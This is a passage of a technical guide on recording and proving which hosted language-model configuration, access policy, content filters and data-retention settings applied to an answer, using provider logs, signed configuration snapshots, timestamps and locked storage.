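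OpenAI's Chat Completions response format has a field called `system_fingerprint`, which labels the configuration of the servers behind the model. Despite its name, the fingerprint isn't a digest of the model's weights. If the value changes while the model's name stays the same, something has probably changed behind the API. An unchanged value is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider can put any value in the field. For example, Ollama, a program for running models locally, copies OpenAI's format and always sets the field to `fp_ollama`.

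The service tier is the priority and price class of a request. Providers generally offer the same model in each tier, but the team should record the tier because slower and faster tiers may run on different equipment. *Struct Usage*, part of an unofficial library for Anthropic's API, lists the tier and the processing location among the values returned with the token counts.

The team also needs to record the settings that affect the answer: the sampling settings where the API still accepts them, the thinking level, the maximum length, and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each conversation). If the team doesn't send a setting, it should record "not sent" rather than today's default, because the provider chooses the default and may change it.

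### What the provider's logs keep

A provider's log is stronger evidence than a record written by the team's own program, because a bug in that program can't affect the log. But the log may not exist unless the team turns on logging beforehand.

Bedrock has two logging systems. CloudTrail, AWS's general record of activity in an account, stores who made each call, when, and with which model, but not the question or the answer. Model invocation logging can store both. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists its fields:

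| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `requestId` | The time and the ID of the call |
| `identity.arn` | The account or role that made it |
| `region` | The Region where the team made the call |
| `modelId` | The name of the model or of an inference profile |
| `input`, `output` | The request and response, with token counts |
| `requestMetadata` | Labels that the team attached |

This log is off by default, and its `region` field gives only the source Region. The schema in *Amazon Bedrock Model Invocation*, published by the security company Panther, also includes an `inferenceRegion` field, which AWS's own list omits. The team should check a real entry from its account for this field and, if the field is missing, match the entry to CloudTrail by request ID.

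CloudTrail's free event history goes back 90 days. The entry for an answer given on 5 January disappears around 5 April, so it would still be available if a complaint came in March. To keep entries longer, the team has to set up permanent storage.

Switching to a different Bedrock endpoint can stop both invocation logging and CloudTrail from recording inference calls. Invocation logging covers the older endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, but not the newer one, `bedrock-mantle`. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail doesn't record inference calls on the newer endpoint by default, and that AWS charges for recording them. These entries also have a different source name, so searches and alerts that filter on the old name miss them. If a developer moves the service to `bedrock-mantle` in December without changing the logging, AWS's logs will contain nothing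 about the January answer.

When the team switches on CloudTrail for the newer endpoint, it also gets a second record of the client library and its version, which it otherwise has to supply itself. AWS's sample entry lists `OpenAI/Python 1.50.0` alongside the model and the service tier.

`requestMetadata` is the only field in the invocation log that the team fills in. In May, AWS extended it to the only calls on the older endpoint that still lacked it (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*, 2026). AWS intends it for splitting costs between teams or projects, but the team could also use it to store the digest of its current configuration snapshot. Each log entry would then identify the exact settings that applied. CloudTrail can record this metadata word for word, so it must not contain passwords or customer data.

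AWS delivers these logs to the customer's own account, where an administrator could edit them, so an auditor can rely on them only if the team stores them safely.

### An example call with a mismatch

In January, a customer asks the example team's support service how to close a security hole in a router. The team's program sends the question to `claude-fable-5` and allows `claude-opus-4-8` as a fallback. The values below follow a sample response from Anthropic, with a location added:

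| Item | Requested | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `claude-fable-5` | `claude-opus-4-8` |
| Fallback | `claude-opus-4-8` allowed | Used after a refusal in the category "cyber" |
| Output | At most 1,024 tokens | Fable 5: 0 tokens; Opus 4.8: 264 tokens |
| Processing location | `us` | `us` |
| API version | `2026-10-21` | Not in the response body |
| Beta flag | `server-side-fallback-2026-07-01` | Not in the response body |
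| Client library | Python, 2.0.0 | Not in the response body |
| Temperature | Not sent | Not in the response body |
| Message ID | None | `msg_01XFUD…` |

A safety classifier on Fable 5 declined the question, which can happen with harmless security questions, and Opus 4.8 answered it. The team's configuration file lists Fable 5 as the main model, so if the team had kept only that file, it would have unknowingly given the auditor the wrong model name. The response's `model` field lists Opus 4.8, and its `usage.iterations` list shows both attempts.

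The mismatch is legitimate because the team asked for this behaviour, as the documentation explains. Without the saved request and the saved page, Anthropic would appear to have quietly substituted a cheaper model.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API tends to send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses don't contain the block that marks a switch, because no model refused those requests. The `model` field and the list of attempts still show the fallback model, Opus 4.8, so the team should save both for every answer, not only after a refusal.

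Streaming, in which the API sends the answer piece by piece, can also cause logging errors. The first message of the stream contains the model's name, and a simple logging program might save only that. If the classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text, but the first message still has only the name Fable 5. To record both models, the program has to read the stream to the end and save the list of attempts that arrives there.

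The team can also let Anthropic choose the fallback, but Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing and may change it, so naming the fallback is better for evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude's consumer apps switch models by default, but API customers have to turn this on. People who run tests also need to know which model answered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, records the model behind each answer.

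### The providers compared

| Service | How to pin a version | What the response returns | Where the processing region is visible | What logs keep | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Versioned name, not a `-latest` one | `model`, service tier, request ID | Project settings and regional web address | Stored responses, for 30 days by default | November 2026 for names, otherwise 2025 |
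| Anthropic's Claude API | Full model ID, not an older short alias | `model`, list of attempts, location, service tier | `usage.inference_geo` | Usage totals by model, workspace and key; traces if the team exports them | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Model ID, or the ID of an inference profile | Depends on the API used | `inferenceRegion` in CloudTrail | Request, response, caller, time and labels, if switched on | September 2026; October 2025 for the region |
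| Microsoft Foundry | Chosen version with `NoAutoUpgrade` | `model` | Deployment type, which sets limits only | Details of each call in Azure Monitor, if switched on | Undated; 2025 for responses and logs |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Versioned name, not a `-latest` one | `modelVersion`, response ID | Address of a regional endpoint; a global one doesn't show it | Requests and responses in BigQuery, if switched on | 2025 |

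A team should recheck the entries from 2025 before it relies on them, since providers revise these services every few weeks.

Anthropic's API shows most clearly which model answered a request, and Bedrock shows most precisely where the request was answered. Microsoft Foundry keeps most of this information in the deployment's settings, so a team that saves only responses will miss it.

### Weights uploaded to a managed service

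A team can also have a model's weights but pay a provider to run them, which falls between serving the model itself and only calling a provider's model. The example team could upload its fine-tuned model to Bedrock. At 140 GB, the model is within the 200 GB limit for text models given in AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*.

Before the upload, the team can take all the steps it would take for its own server. It signs the files, attaches the provenance from its training cluster and copies the model to a storage bucket on AWS. It should then verify the signature against the files in the bucket, because Bedrock will read those copies. The team should also block changes to the bucket until the import has finished.

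After the import, the record no longer includes the digest. According to AWS's *GetImportedModel*, the service can return the model's name, its Amazon Resource Name (ARN, a unique identifier within AWS), the import job, the storage address, the creation time and the architecture. None of these depends on the model's bytes. The storage address is especially easy to trust too much, because it stays the same if someone later replaces the files in the bucket, and then leads to the wrong weights.

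The team can link the signed model to its ARN with an attestation of its own. The subject is the root digest of the signed model, and the predicate contains the import job, the ARN and the date. An auditor can then trace an answer to the ARN in the invocation log, then to the attestation, and then to the signed files. The auditor has to trust AWS for one step, the claim that Bedrock loaded the files it was given. The team should use the ARN and not the model's name, because the team could delete the model and import another under the same name.

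Bedrock also doesn't run the model exactly as signed. For Llama 3 models, it replaces the values of `rope_scaling`, a group of settings in `config.json` that help a model handle longer texts than it first trained on. Bedrock always sets one of these, the scaling factor, to 8. If the team trained its model with a factor of 32, the signature on `config.json` is still valid, but Bedrock uses 8. The attestation should list such overrides, and the team should repeat its quality tests on the imported model. The team can also run the same prompts on its own server and compare the results, which customers of a closed model can't do.

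### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

With a hosted fine-tune, the team uploads only training data. The provider trains its own model on that data and returns a name for the result, so the team never has any weights to sign.

The team can still sign a statement about what it supplied: the digest of the dataset, the name of the base model, the settings and the date. It should use a pinned version of the base model, because otherwise the record doesn't show which version the training started from.

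On the newer Bedrock endpoint, CloudTrail records an uploaded file's name and size but lists no digest. Two files with the same name and size could contain different conversations. The team can download the uploaded file, check that its digest matches the original's, and put that digest in the `metadata` of the fine-tuning job. CloudTrail logs the creation of these jobs by default and lists `metadata` among the fields it records. The provider's log would then connect the job to the exact dataset, although AWS copies the digest without checking it.

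The record of a hosted fine-tune is harder to test later than the record of an uploaded model. When a base model on Bedrock becomes Legacy, its existing fine-tuned versions keep working for a while, but AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on it. Nobody can then repeat the training to check whether the same data gives a similar model. A team that expects to need this comparison has to run the second job while the base model is still Active.

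## Recording who may use a hosted model and under which settings

The auditor may also ask who could have sent January's request, and which filters the question and answer passed through. Cloud consoles mostly show current settings, so the example team needs a copy of the access policy from the time of the request.

### What the record contains

| Item | What to save | What teams tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
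| People and workloads | Users, roles and automated jobs that may call the model | The members of each group |
| Models | The rules that allow or block each model | Models the provider adds later |
| Network | Permitted addresses and private connections | Rules attached to the connection itself |
| API keys | Identifier, owner, creation and expiry dates, never the secret | Keys that no listing shows |
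| Content filters | Identifier, version and scope of each filter | Filters that the organisation imposes |
| Data retention | The setting at each level, for each region | The model's own default |
| Quotas | Limits on requests and tokens | Limits the provider raised for one account |

A list of API keys may not be enough to establish who can use a hosted model. On Bedrock, one command lists a user's long-term keys without their secrets. According to AWS, these keys never expire unless their creator sets a lifetime. Short-term keys don't appear in the list because the customer's own computer generates them, so the team has to record which roles may use keys at all. On the newer `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, CloudTrail entries also show whether a caller used a key and which type it was.

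### Default access to models

Before October 2025, a customer had to switch on each Bedrock model on a page called Model access, so a copy of that page was decent evidence of which models the account could use. On 15 October, accounts got access to all serverless models (those that run without the customer reserving machines) by default, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the page and the permission behind it are gone. Rules that mention this permission no longer have any effect, so a company that had relied on them to keep models switched off lost that control without changing any settings. Its rules against calling particular models still worked.

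Cancelling a model's subscription doesn't block the model either. AWS's *Request access to models* warns that the next call recreates the subscription, and that a rule against subscribing won't stop the first call. To block a model, the team has to deny calls to it.

Default access also has exceptions. Anthropic requires new customers to submit a form about their intended use, unless they call its models through `bedrock-mantle`. A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all access to it, citing a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). The model later returned. Because availability can change, the team should date its list of available models.

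### From attached policies to effective permission

An attached policy is a set of rules on one thing, such as a role (an identity that a person or program takes on to make calls). The effective permission is what remains after AWS combines that policy with every other rule that applies. For a resource with no rules of its own, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* amounts to:

allowed = role's policies AND permissions boundary AND SCPs AND RCPs

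A permissions boundary is an optional limit on what one role or user may do. An organisation can use a service control policy (SCP) to limit what the identities in its accounts may do, and a resource control policy (RCP) to limit what anyone may do to the resources in those accounts. An explicit deny in any of these overrides every allow. If the resource has its own rules, an allow there is sometimes enough even if the role's policies don't mention the action.

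Classmethod, a Japanese consultancy, tested a conflict between these rules in *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). It attached an SCP that denied all Bedrock actions to a test account, then called OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with an administrator role. AWS refused the call on all five routes Classmethod tried. The same script worked before Classmethod attached the SCP and after Classmethod removed it.

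Anyone who had saved only the role's policies would have concluded that the role could use the model. To prove the real outcome later, a team needs five records:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The role's policies and any boundary | The role could have called the model without the SCP |
| The text of the SCP | The organisation denied the call |
| Where the SCP was attached, and the account's place in the organisation | The SCP applied to this account |
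| The log of changes to the SCP | This text was in force at the time |
| The full error message | AWS refused this call because of this SCP |

The message ends with the SCP's ARN, which AWS began adding in early 2026. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* says that the message doesn't include the policy's content and that the ARN appears only within the same account or organisation. An administrator can edit an SCP without changing its ARN, so the team has to save the policy's text as well.

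A program that logs only the error code `access_denied` doesn't record why the call was denied. A service control policy (SCP) can cause this error, but Classmethod also got it with no SCP involved, before AWS released GPT-5.6 to Classmethod's account. Calls failed even though AWS's availability check returned normal values for all four of its fields. Only the message text distinguished the two cases. The SCP error mentioned an explicit deny, while the other error described the model as "not available for this account".

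When Amazon Bedrock forwards a request to another Region, the caller's role needs permission there too. AWS's *How do I resolve the "AccessDeniedException" error* describes calls that fail because the role lacks permission in the destination Region or because a service control policy restricts Bedrock. The record should therefore include the access rules for every Region to which Bedrock may forward requests, even if the team never calls that Region directly.

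### Content filters and their versions

Bedrock's content filters, called guardrails, check prompts and answers for things like violent content or personal data. Since April 2026, an organisation has been able to impose one on all its accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). The organisation's guardrail, the account's and any that the program requests apply together, and the strictest control takes effect. The program's code shows only the guardrails it requests.

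AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes two calls that show which guardrail enforcement settings apply to an account. `DescribeEffectivePolicy` returns the organisation's combined policy for the account, and `ListEnforcedGuardrailsConfiguration` returns the account's own enforced guardrails. The team has to repeat the second call in each Region, because account-level enforcement is set Region by Region.

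A numbered guardrail version can't change, so the guardrail's identifier and version number together identify its content. The team should also save the `input_tags` setting. If it is set to `honor`, a program can mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail checks and leave the rest unchecked. If it is set to `ignore`, the guardrail checks the whole prompt.

CloudTrail records guardrail checks only if the team turns on extra logging. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes two gaps in these entries. If several guardrails checked a prompt, the entry doesn't show which one blocked it. If the program requested no guardrail, the entry shows `ENFORCED` in place of the identifier and version. A separate list gives the identifiers, but in AWS's sample it has no version numbers, so the team has to get the version from the saved policy.

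### Data retention settings

A retention setting determines whether the provider keeps prompts and answers. AWS's *Data retention* lists four modes for Bedrock, from strictest to most permissive:

- `none`: AWS stores nothing.
- `default`: the model's own policy applies.
- `aws_review`: AWS may keep the data, and its staff may read it if the model's provider requires human review.
- `provider_data_share`: an older mode that AWS now treats like `aws_review`.

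A fifth value, `inherit`, defers to the setting at the next level. Bedrock checks the project (a subdivision of an account on the newer endpoint) first, then the account's setting for the request's Region, then the model's default. If the team sets its account to `none` in Frankfurt but leaves Ireland unset, a request sent to Ireland falls back to the model's default, which may allow AWS to keep the text.

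What AWS keeps depends on the model as well as the mode. Claude Opus 4.8 permits `none`, so AWS keeps nothing from it even in a project set to `aws_review`. Claude Fable 5 requires human review and won't run under `none` unless AWS has approved an exception. AWS may keep its prompts and answers for up to 30 days. On the newer endpoint, looking up a model returns the mode in force, the level that set it and the modes the model accepts. The team should save that reply for each model it uses.

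The meaning of a mode can change too. In June 2026, `provider_data_share` allowed AWS to share data with the model's provider. By November, AWS's documentation called the same value a legacy setting and said that Bedrock shares no content with providers. An auditor who used November's documentation to interpret a June record would misunderstand what the team had permitted.

A service control policy (SCP) can stop people from choosing a more permissive data retention mode, but it blocks only new changes. InfoQ recommends an SCP to teams that turned on `provider_data_share` for Fable 5 and want to restore zero retention, but those teams also have to set the mode back to `none`. A Region that nobody configured still uses each model's default, so AWS is also wrong to describe such a rule as ensuring that no data is ever retained.

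### Capturing the record on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

Each cloud has an inventory of current settings, a tool for working out what the rules permit, and a log of administrative changes:

| Cloud | Inventory | Evaluation tool | Log of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS Config | IAM policy simulator | CloudTrail, 90 days unless the team stores it |
| Azure | Azure Resource Graph | "Check access" for roles, Azure Policy for models | Activity log, 90 days |
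| Google Cloud | Cloud Asset Inventory | Policy Troubleshooter, Policy Simulator | Admin Activity logs, 400 days |

The team should export the inventory on a schedule and after every change, run the evaluation tool for each role that calls a model, and copy the log to permanent storage.

**AWS.** In September 2026, AWS added 60 resource types to AWS Config, including organisation policies, enforced guardrails and identity groups (AWS, 2026). The inventory includes them automatically only if the customer records all resource types. The new types don't include group memberships or `bedrock-mantle` projects, so the team should check whether its inventory has them and export them separately if not. The team also needs to export the retention modes and quotas separately.

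The policy simulator shows whether AWS would allow a call, without making it. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, it evaluates SCPs but not RCPs, and its results can differ from live ones where private network connections have their own rules. It also doesn't show which statement in an SCP caused a denial. For the newer endpoint, an SCP identifies the model through a condition. The console can't set a condition that appears only in an SCP, so the team should use the command line for that endpoint.

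The command line can also evaluate policies that are no longer in force. AWS's *How to simulate policies* describes an option that accepts a hierarchy of SCPs as text. In March, the team could supply the role's policies and SCPs that it had saved in January and show the auditor what they permitted, even if someone had since deleted the role.

CloudTrail logs most administrative changes by default, but retention changes on the newer endpoint may be hard to find. A June 2026 copy of AWS's event list for that endpoint has no entry for changing the account's retention mode. It lists project updates, but the logged details don't include the retention mode. The team can change the mode in a test account and look for a log entry. Until it finds one, it should record the current setting every day.

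**Azure.** Azure's inventory covers deployments and their settings, including the content filter. A built-in policy can limit deployments to approved models. The team must record which of the three effects Microsoft lists for the policy (Audit, Deny or Disabled) applies, because Audit only reports a forbidden model and doesn't block it. A company can also write its own rule that denies deployments by model name and version.

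Both rules apply when someone creates or changes a deployment, so a deployment that predates the rule may keep answering requests. The team should compare the approved list with the deployments that exist. The built-in policy also limits Microsoft's model router, which chooses a model for each request, so the approved list helps show which models could have answered.

"Check access" lists a person's roles, but anyone with one of the resource's API keys can call its models without a role, so the team should record whether the resource accepts keys. Changes to group membership are in the log of Microsoft's identity service, not in the Activity log.

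Google Cloud's Policy Troubleshooter shows whether an identity currently has a permission. *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that compares a proposed policy with the current one by replaying access attempts from the last 90 days. The team could submit January's saved policy as the proposal to see which recent attempts would have had a different result. The results won't include permissions that nobody used in those 90 days or the separate organisation policies that restrict models.

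Google's Admin Activity logs are always on and record changes to settings. The Data Access logs, which record who called a model, are off by default for most services.

### Direct accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic

A direct account with OpenAI or Anthropic has fewer layers. OpenAI divides an organisation into projects, Anthropic divides it into workspaces, and each key usually belongs to one project or workspace. Anyone who holds the key can make the calls it permits, so access depends mainly on who has the key and which limits apply to it.

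As of 2025, an administrator could export most of this through either company's administration API: the projects or workspaces, their members, and the keys, each with an identifier and a shortened form of the secret. OpenAI's audit log recorded events such as new keys and changed rate limits, but only after an administrator switched it on. Both companies also offered compliance APIs, which they introduced for the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A team that calls models from its own program should check that these logs cover its API account before relying on them.

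Neither company had an equivalent of the AWS simulator, but the team can test a restriction by sending a harmless request that should fail and saving the error. It should also give each program its own key. If three programs share a key, the team can't tell from the provider's records which of them sent the January request.

### Gaps that appear after an incident

Inherited rules are easy to miss on AWS because the command that lists an account's SCPs returns only those attached directly to it. The team also has to run the command for every organisational unit above the account and for the organisation's root. Moving an account to another unit can also change its permissions without anyone editing a policy, so the record must include the account's position in the organisation as well as the policies.

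A record might show only that the group `support-engineers` could call the model in January. If two people left the group in February, the team can identify them only if it saved a list of members or the identity system's log goes back that far. The team should export the group's members along with the policy, including those in nested groups.

A blocked model may still be reachable by another route. AWS's sample SCP against DeepSeek's models denies `bedrock:*`, but AWS lists the newer endpoint's actions under `bedrock-mantle:`, so the sample doesn't cover calls to the same models there. Classmethod's SCP denied both sets of actions. Claude Platform on AWS has a third service name, `aws-external-anthropic`. An employee might also have an account outside the organisation, where the organisation's SCPs don't apply.

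Many companies also run a gateway, a program that holds one key and forwards requests from many applications, so the provider's log shows the gateway as the caller for every request. The team needs the gateway's own list of permitted users, its routing rules and its request log, and should record whether applications can still reach the provider without going through the gateway.

A log omits events that happened before it was enabled, so the team has to enable the optional CloudTrail entries before an incident. The team should test a log before relying on it by making one harmless call and one harmless settings change, then confirming that both appear with the caller's name.

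## Signing, storing and checking the configuration snapshot

The example team's records of its hosted model are spread over response logs, exports and saved web pages, all of which its own staff could edit. A configuration snapshot gathers the recorded values in one dated file. The team signs the file, has an outside service confirm that it existed by a given time, and stores it where nobody can delete it. The auditor can then check in March that the team didn't write the record after the complaint arrived.

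### What the snapshot contains

A small program, the collector, builds the snapshot. It reads the support service's settings, exports the access rules, saves the provider's documentation and sends the model a harmless test prompt to see what the service reports. On 5 January, the result might look like this, with made-up digests:

```json
{
  "capture": {
    "startedAt": "2027-01-05T14:10:00Z",
    "finishedAt": "2027-01-05T14:10:06Z",
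    "collector": "team/snapshots/capture.yml@main",
    "trigger": "deployment",
    "testMessageId": "msg_01Q7...",
    "failedSources": [],
    "previousSnapshot": "e4b07a..."
  },
  "configuration": {
    "platform": { "value": "claude-api", "source": "team-config" },
    "requestedModel": { "value": "claude-fable-5", "source": "team-config" },
    "allowedFallback": { "value": "claude-opus-4-8", "source": "team-config" },
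    "reportedModel": { "value": "claude-fable-5", "source": "test-response" },
    "requestedRegion": { "value": "us", "source": "team-config" },
    "reportedRegion": { "value": "us", "source": "test-response" },
    "apiVersion": { "value": "2026-10-21", "source": "request-header" },
    "maxTokens": { "value": 1024, "source": "team-config" },
    "temperature": { "value": "not sent", "source": "team-config" },
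    "systemPrompt": { "sha256": "6be1f0...", "source": "team-config" },
    "accessPolicy": { "sha256": "d20c95...", "source": "admin-export" },
    "documentation": { "sha256": "48fa7e...", "source": "provider-website" }
  }
}
```

The `source` fields separate what the team asked for from what the service reported. The reported values come from the test prompt, so they don't show which model answered a particular customer. To record that, the team still has to save the response to each request.

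Values that change with each capture, such as the times and the message ID, go under `capture`. The team can then hash `configuration` alone to get a configuration digest, which stays the same as long as the settings do.

The snapshot contains only digests of the system prompt, the access rules and the documentation page, so the team has to store the original files beside it. The collector should hash the documentation page's text rather than the raw download, because many web pages include scripts or session codes that change with each download.

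The collector must leave out secrets before it hashes anything, since removing one later would change the digest and invalidate the signature. Copying a fixed list of fields is safer than copying everything and deleting the known secrets, because a new library version might add a secret header that isn't on the deletion list. Hashing a secret doesn't always hide it. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so an attacker can hash them all and find the match.

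### Writing the snapshot in canonical JSON

Two programs can write the same JSON data with different spacing or in a different order, and the two files then have different digests. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form that avoids this. It removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the field names, fixes how to write numbers and text, and encodes the result in UTF-8. For example, a program would turn

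```json
{ "requestedModel": "claude-fable-5", "timeoutSeconds": 30.0,
  "maxTokens": 1024 }
```

into

```json
{"maxTokens":1024,"requestedModel":"claude-fable-5","timeoutSeconds":30}
```

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it, and the team should use one of them. Python's built-in JSON library can sort the names and drop the spaces, but it would write the timeout as `30.0` instead of `30`, which gives a different digest.

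Some differences remain even in canonical form:

| Data | What the canonical form does | What the collector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Keeps their order | Sort lists whose order means nothing, such as group members, but not a list of fallbacks |
| Very long numbers | Rounds them: 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 | Store long identifiers as text |
| Accented letters | Leaves them alone, although "é" can be one character or two | Convert names to one form when reading them |
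| Two fields with the same name | Forbids them | Stop with an error |

The first row probably causes the most trouble. If the provider's export lists the same five group members in a different order each time, the team gets a false alarm at every capture.

### Signing it as an in-toto statement

The team can sign the snapshot with cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool for signing containers and ordinary files:

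```
cosign attest-blob snapshot.json \
  --predicate snapshot.json \
  --type <the team's predicate type> \
  --bundle snapshot.sigstore.json
```

The command uses the same file twice. cosign hashes it to get the subject of the in-toto statement, and copies its contents into the predicate:

```json
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "snapshot.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "a91c44..." } }
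  ],
  "predicateType": ".../hosted-model-snapshot/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "capture": { ... },
    "configuration": { ... }
  }
}
```

An auditor who has only the bundle can therefore read all the settings, and can also write the predicate in canonical form, hash it and compare the result with the subject. The snapshot digest needs canonical JSON because programs may rearrange the JSON when they copy it into a statement or a database. The signature doesn't need it because the signed envelope carries the exact bytes of the statement.

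A 2024 copy of Sigstore's *cosign attest blob* lists built-in predicate types for provenance, bills of materials and vulnerability reports. None fits a hosted model's settings, but the command also accepts any URI as a type, so the team can define its own. The URI should include a version number. The software package autogov, which records evidence of code reviews, moved its review predicate to a new URI when one field changed from a placeholder to a real claim, which keeps programs written for the old version from misreading the new one. If other companies need the same format, the team can propose it to in-toto, whose maintainers vet predicates for common uses.

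The collector should sign with a workload identity. The engineers who administer the hosted model shouldn't be able to edit the collector's job, because they could then sign a snapshot that hides a change they made.

### Adding an independent timestamp

The time inside the snapshot comes from the collector's own clock, and the team controls that clock. To convince the auditor, the team needs a timestamp from somebody else. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, specify how to get one from a timestamp authority:

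1. The team's program hashes the data and sends the digest to the authority, usually with a nonce.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. It never sees the data, and the token doesn't identify who asked.
3. The program checks that the token has the right digest and nonce and that the authority's signature is valid.

The token proves that the snapshot existed by a certain time, but in principle the team could have prepared it days earlier. The ID of the test message makes this hard, because nobody could have known it before the provider answered the test prompt.

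The team should sign the snapshot first and then timestamp the signature, as Sigstore's *Timestamps* also recommends. RFC Editor's *RFC 9921*, which covers timestamps in the COSE signature format, treats the two orders as separate modes because they bind different things. If the team timestamped the snapshot first and then signed both, the token would date only the snapshot, and the team could have added the signature in March. As Pinkas (2003) explains in *RFC 3628 Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, a timestamp on the signature also shows that the team signed while its certificate was valid. This is essential with Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

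Rekor also records a time, but in version 1 this is weak evidence. According to Sigstore, the time comes from Rekor's internal clock and isn't part of the append-only structure, so somebody could change it without detection. Rekor version 2 relies on a separate timestamp authority for the time. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes release software that rejects a version 2 setup without a timestamp authority, because nobody could verify the resulting signatures.

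Current versions of cosign contact a timestamp authority by default when they need one. The 2024 copy of the command's options shows no default authority, so a team with an older version should check that its bundles contain a timestamp token. Sigstore lists several public authorities, including its own, FreeTSA and DigiCert. An organisation can also run its own authority, which is fine for internal records but wouldn't persuade the auditor.

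### What the signature proves

If every check passes, the auditor knows that this collector recorded these values by the time in the token, say 14:10:09 on 5 January.

The signature covers only what the service reported, so it doesn't show which weights the provider ran. It also doesn't show whether the settings stayed the same a minute later, and how soon the team can detect a change depends on how often it takes snapshots.

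### Storage that blocks deletion

The team should store each snapshot in write-once storage, together with its bundle and the files it refers to. On AWS, for example, Object Lock protects a stored file until a date the customer sets. In governance mode, administrators with a special permission can still delete the file before that date. In compliance mode, even the account owner can delete it early only by closing the whole account. The team needs compliance mode if the snapshots must hold up as evidence when its own staff could be suspected of tampering. Microsoft and Google offer similar locks.

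The lock also preserves mistakes. If the collector saves an API key by accident, the key stays in storage until the lock expires, so the team has to revoke it. Personal data is harder to handle, because a former employee may have a right to have their name deleted. The export of the access rules probably contains names, so the team can keep it in separate storage with a shorter lock. The snapshot contains only the export's digest, so the snapshot's signature stays valid after the team deletes the export. However, the auditor can no longer see who had access.

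Nobody can delete a locked snapshot, but somebody might withhold one or stop the collector from running. The remaining signatures would still verify, so checks should fail when a file is missing, as Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* advises. Each snapshot's `previousSnapshot` field contains the digest of the one before it, so a missing snapshot leaves a visible break in the chain. The field can't reveal that the newest snapshot is missing, but an hourly schedule can. The team should treat the settings during a gap as unknown rather than assume that nothing changed.

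Timestamp authorities' certificates expire too, so a team that has to keep snapshots for many years should get a new timestamp over the old one before the certificate expires.

### Attaching the snapshot to each answer

When the team deploys a new release, the collector runs first, and the deployment script gives the new release the snapshot digest. The program then writes the digest into the log entry for every answer:

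```json
{
  "time": "2027-01-05T14:22:31Z",
  "messageId": "msg_01TB4...",
  "reportedModel": "claude-fable-5",
  "snapshot": "a91c44..."
}
```

In March, the team can trace the answer to its log entry and from there to the snapshot, then check the snapshot's signature and timestamp.

The digest is misleading if the program doesn't run with the settings in the snapshot. For instance, an engineer might override the model's name on one server. At startup, the program should compare its actual settings with the snapshot and exit if they differ.

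If the configuration digest changes between captures without a deployment, the program should switch to the new snapshot. The team must also mark the answers given since the last matching capture as uncertain, because it doesn't know exactly when the change happened.

### When to take snapshots

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployment | The team's own changes to code, prompt and settings | Changes in the provider's console, and changes by the provider |
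| A schedule | Any change that is still in place at the next capture | Short changes between two captures |
| Change events from the cloud's log | Short changes by the team's administrators | Changes that the cloud doesn't log, and changes by the provider |

Suppose an administrator switches off a content filter for 15 minutes. If the team takes a snapshot every hour and the change starts at a random moment, the chance that a snapshot falls within it is:

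chance = length of change ÷ time between snapshots = 15 ÷ 60 = 1/4

The hourly schedule misses three in four changes that last 15 minutes. With a snapshot every 15 minutes, the team would catch every change that lasts at least 15 minutes, but it would take about 35,000 snapshots a year instead of 8,760. Each snapshot requires a test call and, with public Sigstore, a public log entry.

The formula assumes that the change and the schedule are unrelated. If a faulty script switches the filter off every night from 02:20 to 02:35 and the collector runs on the hour, no snapshot will record the change. The team can avoid this by running the collector at a new random minute each hour. The chance of detecting the change is then one in four each night, and the chance of detecting it at least once in 30 nights is 1 − (3/4)³⁰, or 99.98%.

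The example team should use all three triggers. Change events catch most of what an hourly schedule misses, and the schedule catches changes that produce no event, such as a provider moving an alias.

### Comparing two snapshots

The quickest comparison is between the two configuration digests. If they match, the recorded settings are the same. If not, this command shows the fields that differ:

```
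diff <(jq -S .configuration old.json) \
     <(jq -S .configuration new.json)
```

For the system prompt, access rules and documentation, it shows only that the digest changed, so the team also has to compare the saved files.

The deployment script can decide most cases automatically:

| Difference | What to do |
|---|---|
| A source failed or a value is missing | Block the release |
| The reported model is neither the requested one nor an allowed fallback | Block the release |
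| The model, region, content filter or data retention changed without an approved request | Block the release |
| The access rules changed | Block until somebody has compared the two exports |
| The system prompt, API version or client library changed | Release only if the quality tests pass |
| Only the documentation changed | Release, and have somebody read the new page |

Blocking on documentation changes would be a mistake, because providers edit these pages often and engineers who have to override the check every week will soon stop reading its results.

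cosign can apply such rules itself. Sigstore shows how to write them in the policy languages CUE and Rego and test them against an attestation on a container image. The rules apply to the predicate, which is another reason to put the settings there and not only a digest.

A scheduled snapshot cannot block a change, because the service is already running with the new settings. The same rules should alert somebody instead.

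### A complaint in March

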